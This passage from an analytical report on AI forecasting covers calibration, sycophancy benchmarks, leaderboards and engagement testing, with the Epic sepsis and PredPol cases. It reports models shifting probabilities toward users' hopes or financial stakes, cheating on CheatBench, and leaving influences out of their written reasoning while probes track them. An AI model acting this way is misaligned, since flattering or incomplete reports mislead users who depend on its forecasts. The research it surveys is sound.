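The experiments are a limited guide to what customers would choose. Each participant received only one kind of reply, so none of them chose between the two. Participants reported whether they would come back, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a liking for praise.

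A bigger difference for forecasting is that a quarrel has no outcome that could later prove the adviser wrong. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, a firm gains most by agreeing with its customers when they can't find out whether it was right. Somebody who asks whether their start-up will get funding eventually finds out, and may then trust an overoptimistic model less. A single conversation can't show whether that happens.

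### When the user states a view

A model that changes its answer when a user disagrees may be right to do so, because the user may have relevant information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of maths and medical questions that counted 58.2% of cases as sycophantic, but models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%. For uncertain events, it is even harder to tell a sensible revision from a sycophantic one, because nobody yet knows the correct answer.

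Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separated sycophancy from treating an opinion as evidence by asking models for the same probability three times. The first request contained no opinion. In the second, another person with a randomly chosen first name believed the outcome would happen. In the third, the user believed it. If a model treats an opinion only as evidence, it shouldn't matter much whether the opinion comes from the user or a stranger. They therefore measured sycophancy as how much further the model moved towards the opinion when it was the user's.

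They tested six small or inexpensive models on three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a particular culture. All six models' estimates moved further when the belief was the user's. The table shows how far this extra movement would shift an estimate of 50%.

| Model | 50% would become |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% |
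| GPT-4o-mini | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76% |

The two commercial models moved least. Most of GPT-4o-mini's movement came from being given anyone's opinion, and a stranger's belief would raise a probability of 50% to 58%. The largest figure, for Llama 3.2 1B, also depends on the method. When Atwell and colleagues asked that model for each probability five times, the extra movement fell to the equivalent of 50% becoming 59%.

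They also tested whether the user's view moved models away from the answer that their own probabilities implied. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 40% chance, then learns of some new evidence. It estimates that this evidence had a 60% chance of appearing if the outcome is going to happen, and 30% if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives

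(0.6 × 0.4)/(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 57%.

If the correct probability is 57%, and a model gives 65% based on the evidence alone but 72% when the user also believes the outcome will happen, sycophancy has increased its error from 8 points to 15. The same 7-point shift would accidentally correct a model that gave 50% based on the evidence alone.

Sycophancy increased error in some cases and reduced it in others, so its overall effect was small and went in different directions for different models. Without any opinions, the models' typical error was already between 20 and 45 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the user's view raised it only from 26.9 to 27.3 points. Atwell and colleagues stress that sycophancy increased error when a model had already gone too far towards the outcome, but that is true by arithmetic, since any further movement in the same direction must increase the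 error.

It is unclear how much of this sycophancy comes from misplaced trust in the user as a source. If models treat a user's opinion as evidence, an expert's opinion should move them more than a beginner's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were more likely to adopt a claim when its stated source was more reliable, and that they sided with a reliable source over the user more often than not. But *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users' opinions overrode models' learned knowledge, whatever expertise the users claimed. Sycophancy also depends on wording. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments that found much less of it when users asked a question than when they made a statement, and more when they wrote in the first person.

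Training can also reduce the effect. Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on the answers that came closest to Bayes' rule, instead of the answers people preferred. The extra movement towards the user's view shrank from the equivalent of raising a 50% probability to 76% to the equivalent of raising it to 53%. A second method used the same pairwise comparisons as preference training but marked the more consistent probability as the winner. With that method, the extra movement was equivalent to raising 50% to 60%. Whether training on pairwise comparisons produces sycophancy therefore depends on how the winner is chosen. Probabilities that are consistent with one another can still be wrong, and correcting that requires training or testing on real outcomes.

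### Rewarding a model for agreeing with mistakes

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, sycophantic to see whether its calibration would suffer. The training questions had wrong answers planted in them. The model gained a point for agreeing with the wrong answer, lost a point for contradicting it, and could gain up to half a point more for confident language. Sahoo then gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to this model, the original model, and a third version trained on correct answers.

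| Version of Qwen3-8B | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.7 points | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 9.9 points | 53.9% |
| Trained on sycophantic rewards | 10.3 points | 54.9% |

Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The increase of 0.6 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). If only chance were at work, a difference at least this large would appear about 38% of the time. Sahoo also corrected each version's probabilities with a formula fitted to a separate set of questions. This left the sycophantic version with an error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.7 for the version trained on correct answers and 6.0 for the original model.

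The experiment doesn't prove that sycophantic rewards are harmless. The uncertainty around each figure is several times larger than the measured increase, so a real effect of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model had corrected the planted mistake in two out of three sample questions, and Sahoo thinks its earlier training helped it resist. More importantly, the final test contained no user opinions to agree with and used the hidden probabilities of the options rather than stated ones, so a model could agree with every mistaken user and still pass.

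A developer or customer can also change a model's confidence without training it. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same maths problems with two instructions. In the first, they praised caution and invited the model to express doubt when unsure. In the second, they praised competence and asked for confident, concise answers. The model expressed doubt in 13% to 17% of its answers under the first instruction and 4% under the second. It gave four confident wrong answers under the first and eight under the second.

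With only 24 answers for each combination of instruction and reasoning effort, the difference between four and eight could easily be due to chance. The change in tone is more believable, since the instructions came close to specifying it. If it carries over to forecasting, a company could make its forecasts sound surer by editing one sentence of the instructions, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

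### When the user has a stake in the forecast

The most direct evidence on forecasts comes from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI systems. In one of its ten categories, models give their best estimate of the probability of an uncertain event. Phan and colleagues compared each model's average answer to a neutral question with its answer when the user also stated a view or mentioned an investment. The neutral answer serves as a private forecast, which is hard to obtain from a human forecaster.

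The score is the shift in the model's estimate as a percentage of the largest shift possible in that direction. If a model's neutral estimate is 40% and the user hopes the event will happen, the estimate could rise by at most 60 points, so a score of 10 means it rises by 6 points, to 46%. If the user hopes it won't happen, the same score means a fall of 4 points, to 36%.

All nine models that Phan and colleagues tested had positive scores. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 9, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 16 and Kimi K3 scored 20. A score of 10 would move a probability of 40% to 46%, and the highest score, 35, would move it to 61%. If the true chance is 40%, forecasting 46% adds only 0.0036 to the expected Brier score of 0.24, but forecasting 61% adds 0.044.

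A model's record in the other categories did not predict its lean well. Grok 4.7 cheated most overall, averaging 78% across the ten categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, but they scored almost the same here, at 11 and 10. A customer therefore can't assume that a model that behaves honestly in other work will give the most independent forecasts.

Unlike Atwell and colleagues, Phan and colleagues did not compare the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of the same opinion from a stranger, so some of the shift towards the user's view could be a response to evidence. The score also averages forecasts about AI investment with other forecasts, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from a financial stake.

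### From agreeable answers to forecasts

None of these studies traced the effect of users' ratings through training to a biased forecast of a real event. Leng and colleagues linked preference training to overconfidence, but only on questions that already had answers. Phan and colleagues measured bias in forecasts but not its cause. The figures from Cheng and colleagues are a poor guide to how large the bias in forecasts would be, since a model that endorses half of its users' bad behaviour might still shift a probability by only a few percentage points.

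The evidence on overconfidence probably carries over to forecasts better than the evidence on agreeing with users. A model can be overconfident without any information about the user, but it can lean towards a user's hopes only if its input reveals them. A service that sends the model questions without details about the user therefore removes much of the opportunity. But many people will ask about their own start-up, illness or court case, and will reveal what they want while describing it.

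Forecasts may be more vulnerable to this distortion than other answers, because people usually have to rate them before the outcome is known. A rater can check the answer to a maths problem and mark down one that is pleasing but wrong. With a forecast, they can judge only how sensible, confident or welcome it seems. Unless developers add a reward based on outcomes, these ratings do not favour the more accurate number.

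An AI forecaster can also bias its forecasts differently for each customer, which a weather service can't do with a single published forecast. Suppose the true chance of an event is 40%, and a model tells hopeful users 46% and fearful users 36%. If there are equal numbers of each, the average forecast is 41%, so the overall bias is only one point even though every user's forecast is shifted in the direction they prefer. Checking the 46% forecasts separately would eventually reveal the problem, but a 6-point gap would take about 270 independent outcomes to reach two standard errors. Asking the model the same question on behalf of both kinds of user would show the 10-point difference before the event happened.

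## How well calibrated are AI forecasters when their forecasts are scored?

The best AI forecasters now score about as well as expert human forecasters. But the public rankings combine calibration and resolution in one score, so a good rank doesn't show that a system's probabilities are calibrated. Researchers who measured calibration separately in a few open models found that the stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, and clearly too high in the model they studied most closely. Developers can reduce such errors by rewarding a model for accurate probabilities or by correcting its probabilities afterwards.

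### Why tests on past events can leak the answer

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask about events that have already happened, but the forecaster may have access to the outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The model's training data may include the outcome, as when a model trained on text up to June is asked to predict an election held in April. Or the material the model receives during the test may contain later information, such as a news article updated after the vote.

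Even one article that leaks the result could inflate a forecaster's score considerably. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, gave a small forecasting model news articles along with each question. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. An article can mention the answer without leaking the result, for example by listing the candidates for a job, but the score alone can't distinguish this from a leak.

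Live tests avoid both kinds of leak by asking only about events that haven't happened yet, but the forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. On one question, bots forecast how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. In all, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions.

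Ten professional forecasters, chosen by Metaculus for their past records, answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It had picked those bots by their scores on questions outside the 99, which avoids the winner's curse, since luck on those questions would give a bot no advantage on the 99.

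The score for each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / professionals' probability of what happened).

If the bots say 40%, the professionals say 50%, and the event happens, the bots score −22. Like the Brier score, this score rewards honest probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely. The last column of the table converts each average into a probability.

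| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability of an outcome to which professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). The remaining gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined ranking. Most bots were much worse than the best ones. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a customer who picks a bot at random shouldn't expect expert accuracy.

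Metaculus also compares language models by running them with the same instructions. In the spring, GPT-5.1 came first with an average score of 11.3 against the other models, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.9), GPT-5.2 (8.6) and o3 (8.5). All but o3 were high-effort versions. The gaps were too small to establish a winner, and no Google model was in the top twelve. The tournament ended in April, so its results are a poor guide to the latest models.

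The developers of the best bots add a lot to the underlying model, such as several rounds of news searches and averaging repeated forecasts. The GPT-5.1 bot with Metaculus's plain instructions finished only 18th overall. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated in November that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind these specialised systems.

People and bots also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer competition and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

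### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced it, found that expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. In October 2025 the experts were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

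By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. In Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, combined several language models with news searches. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, compared with about 0.15 for xAI's two submissions and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, because a test with wide margins of error can miss a real difference.

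The comparison is also indirect. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Good Judgment also points out that early results can be unstable. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one did by mid-April, after more questions had been settled.

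### Copying the market price

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Forecasters usually see the market's probability, or price, from ten days before their forecasts are due. A system can therefore get a good score by repeating that price. GPT-4.5 gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

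In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying alone. ForecastBench publishes an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which the table converts back into Brier scores.

| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models without the price | 0.235 |
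| The same models with the price | 0.102 |
| Copying the price | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

Without the market price, the test models did little better than answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. They improved greatly when they were given the price, but they would have done better still by copying it exactly.

Dominus also tested 527 entries separately and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. After allowing for the number of tests, none was reliably more accurate. The article says it compared the entries with the market price the forecasters saw, but the scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so the test was harder than the article suggests. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did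 no better than they would have by copying it.

Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so it is fair to judge them without correcting for the 527 attempts. Without that correction, both have a statistically significant lead. Unlike most of the other systems, they probably add information to the market price.

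Copying a market price isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible forecaster uses the best evidence available. But a company asking whether its own product will launch on time usually has no market price to give the AI. On such questions, a weak system may score closer to 0.235, although Cassi AI's system might do much better.

### How much bias a good score can hide

Leaderboard scores are a poor way to detect shading. If a calibrated forecaster adds five percentage points to every probability, its expected Brier score rises by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Dominus estimated Cassi AI's lead over the market at 0.022, with a 95% interval from about 0.006 to 0.040. Adding 13 percentage points would raise the expected score by 0.017, about the margin of error in that estimate.

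Comparing the average forecast with how often the events happened would reveal a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low much sooner. If a forecaster says 55% on 400 independent questions whose true chance is 50%, the standard error of the observed frequency is 2.5 points, so the 5-point excess equals two standard errors. ForecastBench may already have enough forecasts to check some systems this way, but its headline index can't replace the check.

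### Training a model on outcomes

Preference training rewards answers that people like, but developers can instead reward a model for probabilities that match what happens. The model gives a probability, the developer scores it against the outcome, and training makes better-scoring forecasts more likely. Developers mostly use past events that the model hasn't learned about, so information about the outcomes can leak to the model and spoil the training as well as the test.

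The reward needs some care when the model has to name an outcome as well as give a probability. With the Brier score alone, a model asked who will win an election could name somebody who isn't standing, give that answer a probability of 0%, and get a perfect score. OpenForesight, a collection of about 52,000 training questions with news articles, tells the model about a scoring rule that prevents this. If the model gives its answer a probability p, it scores −(1 − p)² when the answer is right and −1 − p² when it is wrong. If the answer's real chance of being right is q, the expected score is

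−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)(1 + p²) = q² − 1 − (p − q)².

The last term is zero only when the model's stated probability, p, equals the answer's chance of being right, q, so the model gets its best average score by stating p honestly. Because of the q² term, the model also scores higher when it chooses the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right scores −0.84 on average if the model says 40%, and −1.09 if it says 90%.

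Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained on these questions. The company Eternis made it from the open model Qwen3-8B by rewarding forecasts based on how they compared with known outcomes. It was still overconfident. On 296 test questions, it gave its answers an average probability of about 50%, but only about 37% were right. So stating the scoring rule in the instructions and training on outcomes didn't guarantee calibration. The exact reward matters a lot, because one that counts only right and wrong answers gives the model no reason to lower its confidence in a guess.

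The same researchers made a clearer comparison on maths, between Qwen3-8B and a version they trained with a method that adjusts its reasoning and its stated confidence separately. They gave both versions 145 contest problems, with four attempts at each. The expected calibration error was 27 percentage points for the original model and 12.5 for the trained one. These are the best figures they obtained for each version without looking inside the model, and both were measured after a correction to the model's confidence. Training therefore seems to have helped beyond what correction could do. But the two figures are not based on the same measure of confidence, because the original model's comes from the probabilities it gave its words and the trained model's from what it stated. Maths problems also have answers that a model can work out, so the gain may not carry over to forecasts.

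### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

It is cheaper to leave the model alone and correct its output. A common method is *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p/(1 − p)).

Here p is the original probability and p′ the corrected one. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. In Sahoo's multiple-choice experiment, a formula fitted to separate questions cut the original model's calibration error from 9.7 points to 6.0 without retraining.

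Eternis-Forecaster 8B's errors, however, were mostly in its high probabilities. Events it gave a 93% chance happened 70% of the time, and events it gave a 75% chance happened 44% of the time. Its probabilities below 50% were nearly calibrated. A Platt correction that fixed both of the high figures would also turn 40% into 21%, making a forecast that was about right too low. A more flexible rule could correct only the high probabilities, but it would need more past forecasts to fit.

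A one-to-one correction to a model's forecasts leaves their resolution unchanged. Training can improve both calibration and resolution because it can change how the model uses evidence. A correction that works on one kind of question may fail on another, and a single correction can't remove a bias that depends on which customer is asking.

### What a model's internal activity reveals

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for a better probability in the language model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Without changing the model, they trained a *probe*, a small program that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the model's answer will turn out to be right.

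The table compares the probe with the probabilities the models stated. The last two columns give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Right ranked above wrong, stated | Right ranked above wrong, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
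| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 9.3 points | 4.4 points | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28.7 points | 5.4 points | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25.5 points | 10.2 points | 69% | 78% |

The probe was much better calibrated than the stated probabilities for all three models, but it had the advantage of learning from thousands of answers that the researchers had already marked right or wrong. They left the stated probabilities uncorrected. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did. They were mainly off in scale, which an ordinary correction might have fixed without looking inside the model.

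The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence that a model can contain information that doesn't appear in its output. For that model, the probe was also better at ranking the answers, and the difference remained after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed a probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the equivalent difference could have been due to chance.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", which goes further than the evidence. Suppose a stock analyst pauses longer before making a bad forecast. A listener who has kept records could use the pauses to predict which forecasts will fail, but the analyst may not know that the pauses mean anything. A probe could be picking up a similar signal. It shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model treats this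 information as its own estimate and then reports something else.

For the same reason, the gap isn't proof of dishonesty. If a human forecaster's private forecast were better than the published one, that would be strong evidence of inconsistency, because the forecaster knows what both numbers mean. But here the researchers constructed the private number themselves. A better test would keep the evidence the same and change what the user wants to hear. If the stated probability moved and the probe's estimate didn't, that would at least show that the gap depends on the audience.

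To test whether models' written explanations reveal what influenced their forecasts, the researchers removed news articles one at a time from Eternis-Forecaster 8B's instructions. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five points, but in 107 of them the reasoning showed no change beyond normal variation. The probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the forecast, even in those 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", although leaving out an influence isn't the same as lying about it.

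The model was more open about false evidence, but also easily misled by it. When a made-up article was inserted, the model adopted and cited its claims on 81% of 489 questions. A company that wanted a favourable forecast might therefore only need to publish favourable articles.

Goodfire, which sells tools for examining AI models, did this research with Eternis, and Goodfire's AI platform ran the experiments under human supervision. The largest result is too big for a small choice of method to explain, but other groups should check it on the models people pay for.

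### Rare events, distant events and missing customers

Live tests provide little evidence of how well AI forecasters are calibrated on rare events. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 1% chance to events that happen 2% of the time. After 400 independent forecasts, we would expect eight events instead of four, which is only about two standard errors too many. That difference would matter a lot to an insurer, but few tournaments include 400 such questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, but most of those were close to being settled, unlike questions about a rare disaster that might happen at any time.

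Forecasts of distant events are even harder to assess. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but those scored so far mostly cover the next few weeks or months. By the time a ten-year forecast can be scored, the developer will probably have replaced the model many times. Accuracy over three months may not carry over to ten years, just as the accuracy of next-day rain forecasts in Oklahoma City didn't carry over to the seven-day forecasts.

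Some subjects may also be unusually hard to forecast. Alexander reports that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, which it did. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single miss. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they were also clearly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won. Businesses and governments often need forecasts of this kind.

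Finally, the questions in these tests don't come from anyone who wants a particular answer. A tournament question about Tesla's deliveries, for example, doesn't include the fact that the user owns Tesla shares. The developers want a high score, and the best way to get one is usually to be accurate, although prizes can also reward exaggeration. In the CheatBench tests, all nine models moved their probabilities towards the user's view or financial interest. A model could do that with every customer and still come first on ForecastBench, because the benchmark's questions don't include a user's views or interests.

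## How could procurement and engagement metrics select a pleasing AI forecaster?

A company can end up with an AI forecaster that tells people what they want to hear even if nobody asked for one. A business may buy the system whose answers look best in a demonstration, before anyone knows the outcomes. The maker of a consumer app may keep whichever version brings more users back. Either decision can take a few days or weeks, but it can take years to find out that a forecaster says 20% when it should say 15%. There is no public evidence that either process has made a deployed AI forecaster biased toward pleasing answers. The nearest evidence comes from AI predictors that spread despite poor accuracy, and from an experiment with simulated customers.

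### Buying a forecaster before the results are in

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new product will make a profit within three years. It tries five AI forecasters, which put the chance at 25%, 30%, 35%, 45% and 60%. The company can compare their explanations, their prices and their makers' accuracy figures, but it can't check the forecasts for three years. Even then, one outcome will reveal little about which probability was right. If the manager who proposed the product helps to choose the forecaster, he or she may well find the 60% forecast the most insightful.

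Choosing the highest of several honest bids also makes the winning forecast too high on average, but that error may affect only one toll road. Here, if the system said 60% because of a random error, its next forecast will be no more optimistic than anyone else's. But if it said 60% because it leans towards its user's hopes, that bias will affect every later question the company asks it.

A demonstration tells a buyer little about a forecaster's accuracy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, describes asking FutureSearch's AI forecaster whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecaster took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A rival product from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but forecasters who rely on the same public evidence can make the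 same error, and nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

The writer also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, which the writer's own movement was working towards. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. The writer decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at such an unusual question, but admitted rejecting them as soon as they challenged a cherished view. The writer may be right about unusual questions, but a buyer who trusts a system's welcome answers and finds reasons to doubt its unwelcome ones will tend to prefer a system that gives fewer unwelcome ones.

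### Keeping the version that users like

Companies with consumer apps can show different versions to different users and keep the one that does better on an *engagement metric*, such as return visits or thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update partly because the people who tried it seemed to like it.

Small preferences can add up over many such tests. Suppose a company tests a new version of its forecaster every two weeks. By accident, each new version leans towards users' hopes by one percentage point more or one point less than the current version, with equal probability. Users care mostly about other things, such as speed and tone, so the version with the larger lean wins only 60% of the tests. The lean then grows on average by

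0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 points per test,

or 2.6 points a year. If the version with the larger lean always won, the lean would grow by 13 points a year. Nobody at the company has to look at a single probability for this to happen.

The bias toward pleasing forecasts would stop growing if users noticed it and trusted the app less. Engagement testing could even favour accuracy on questions that settle quickly, such as tomorrow's football results, because users would see which version was right. To show that engagement testing had biased a real product, researchers would need both the approval ratings and the calibration of successive versions.

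### Why approval tests finish first

Suppose a forecaster says 20%, and a buyer wants to know whether the true figure is lower. A common standard for such a test allows a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a calibrated forecaster and requires an 80% chance of catching a miscalibrated one. If the stated probability is p and the true one is q, the number of independent forecasts with known outcomes that the test needs is about

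n = [1.96√(p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)².

Detecting that a forecaster's 20% forecasts are too high takes about 470 forecasts if the true probability is 15%, but only about 42 if it is 5%. A calibrated forecaster would see about eight events in 42 forecasts of 20%, so three or fewer would be a strong sign that the forecasts are too high. It rained after only 5.5% of The Weather Channel's 20% forecasts, which would have failed such a test after about five months in a single city.

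Approval tests need far more observations, but the company can collect them much faster. If users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the current version's rated answers and 61% of the new version's, the company needs about 37,500 ratings of each version to detect the difference by the same standard. The table assumes that the company collects 10,000 ratings a day for each version, and that the buyer of a forecasting service asks 20 questions a month and gets a forecast of 20% on four of them.

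| What the test has to detect | Observations needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| A stated 20% that should be 5% | 42 outcomes | 10 months |
| A stated 20% that should be 15% | 470 outcomes | 10 years |
| A one-point rise in approval | 75,000 ratings | 4 days |

The buyer also has to wait for the last outcomes to arrive. It can save time by pooling forecasts of all probabilities. If the forecaster adds five percentage points to every forecast, about 500 pooled forecasts would usually reveal the bias, and the buyer would have asked that many questions in just over two years. But pooling misses errors that cancel out across forecasts.

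The company behind a popular app could check the app's calibration much faster than this buyer could, because users might ask thousands of questions a day. But many of those questions would concern the same elections and sports matches, so they wouldn't be independent. The company may also never learn what happened to a user's job application or court case.

### Epic's sepsis warnings

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a predictor can spread widely before outsiders have properly checked it. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and updates the score every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

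In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared Epic's sepsis scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Patients with sepsis had higher scores than patients without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. The model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but still missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. The study also found that the scores were poorly calibrated.

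The gap came partly from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that mattered to patients. Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers had left out the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model.

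In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four health systems.

| Version and source | Chance that a patient with sepsis scored higher |
|---|---|
| Original, Epic's figures | 76–83% |
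| Original, Michigan study (2021) | 63% |
| Original, four health systems (2026) | 65–84% |
| Rebuilt, Epic's figures | 83–86% |
| Rebuilt, four health systems (2026) | 82–92% |

Outside testing therefore supported Epic's figures for the rebuilt version. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false alarms. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert in some hospitals but not others. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

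None of this shows that Epic biased its model to please hospitals, since neither false alarms nor missed cases please staff. But the model may have seemed more accurate to clinicians than it was. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients. In that study, the model seemed accurate when the researchers included predictions made after tests or treatment for sepsis had begun. Clinicians already suspected sepsis by then, so an alert was likely to seem right to them. The model's agreement with clinicians resembles sycophancy, although it probably came from training the model on their own decisions. There is no evidence that hospitals chose the model because it agreed with their staff.

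Price and convenience are better explanations. Epic does not charge for the model, which is part of software that hospitals already use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a STAT News investigation, which reported that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that its voluntary reward programme requires a sepsis model but accepts one from another company or from the hospital itself. Even so, Epic's model would be an easy way to qualify, whether or not it was the most accurate.

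### Crime predictions in Plainfield

Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that predicted where and when crimes were likely to happen. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of the software's predictions from February to December 2018. Each specified a type of crime, a police shift and an area about 500 feet square. Fewer than 100 matched a crime reported to the police, a success rate below 0.5%.

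That rate makes the software look worse than it was. Geolitica made 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield had only about one reported crime a day of the types it predicted. Even if the software had predicted every one of those crimes, only about 1.4% of its predictions would have been right. It predicted only 34 of the 336 reported crimes, or 10%, which is a more informative measure. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) judged this only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. Some predictions may have matched crimes that nobody reported, since victims report fewer than half of violent crimes. Geolitica doesn't seem to have attached probabilities to these predictions, so we can't test their calibration.

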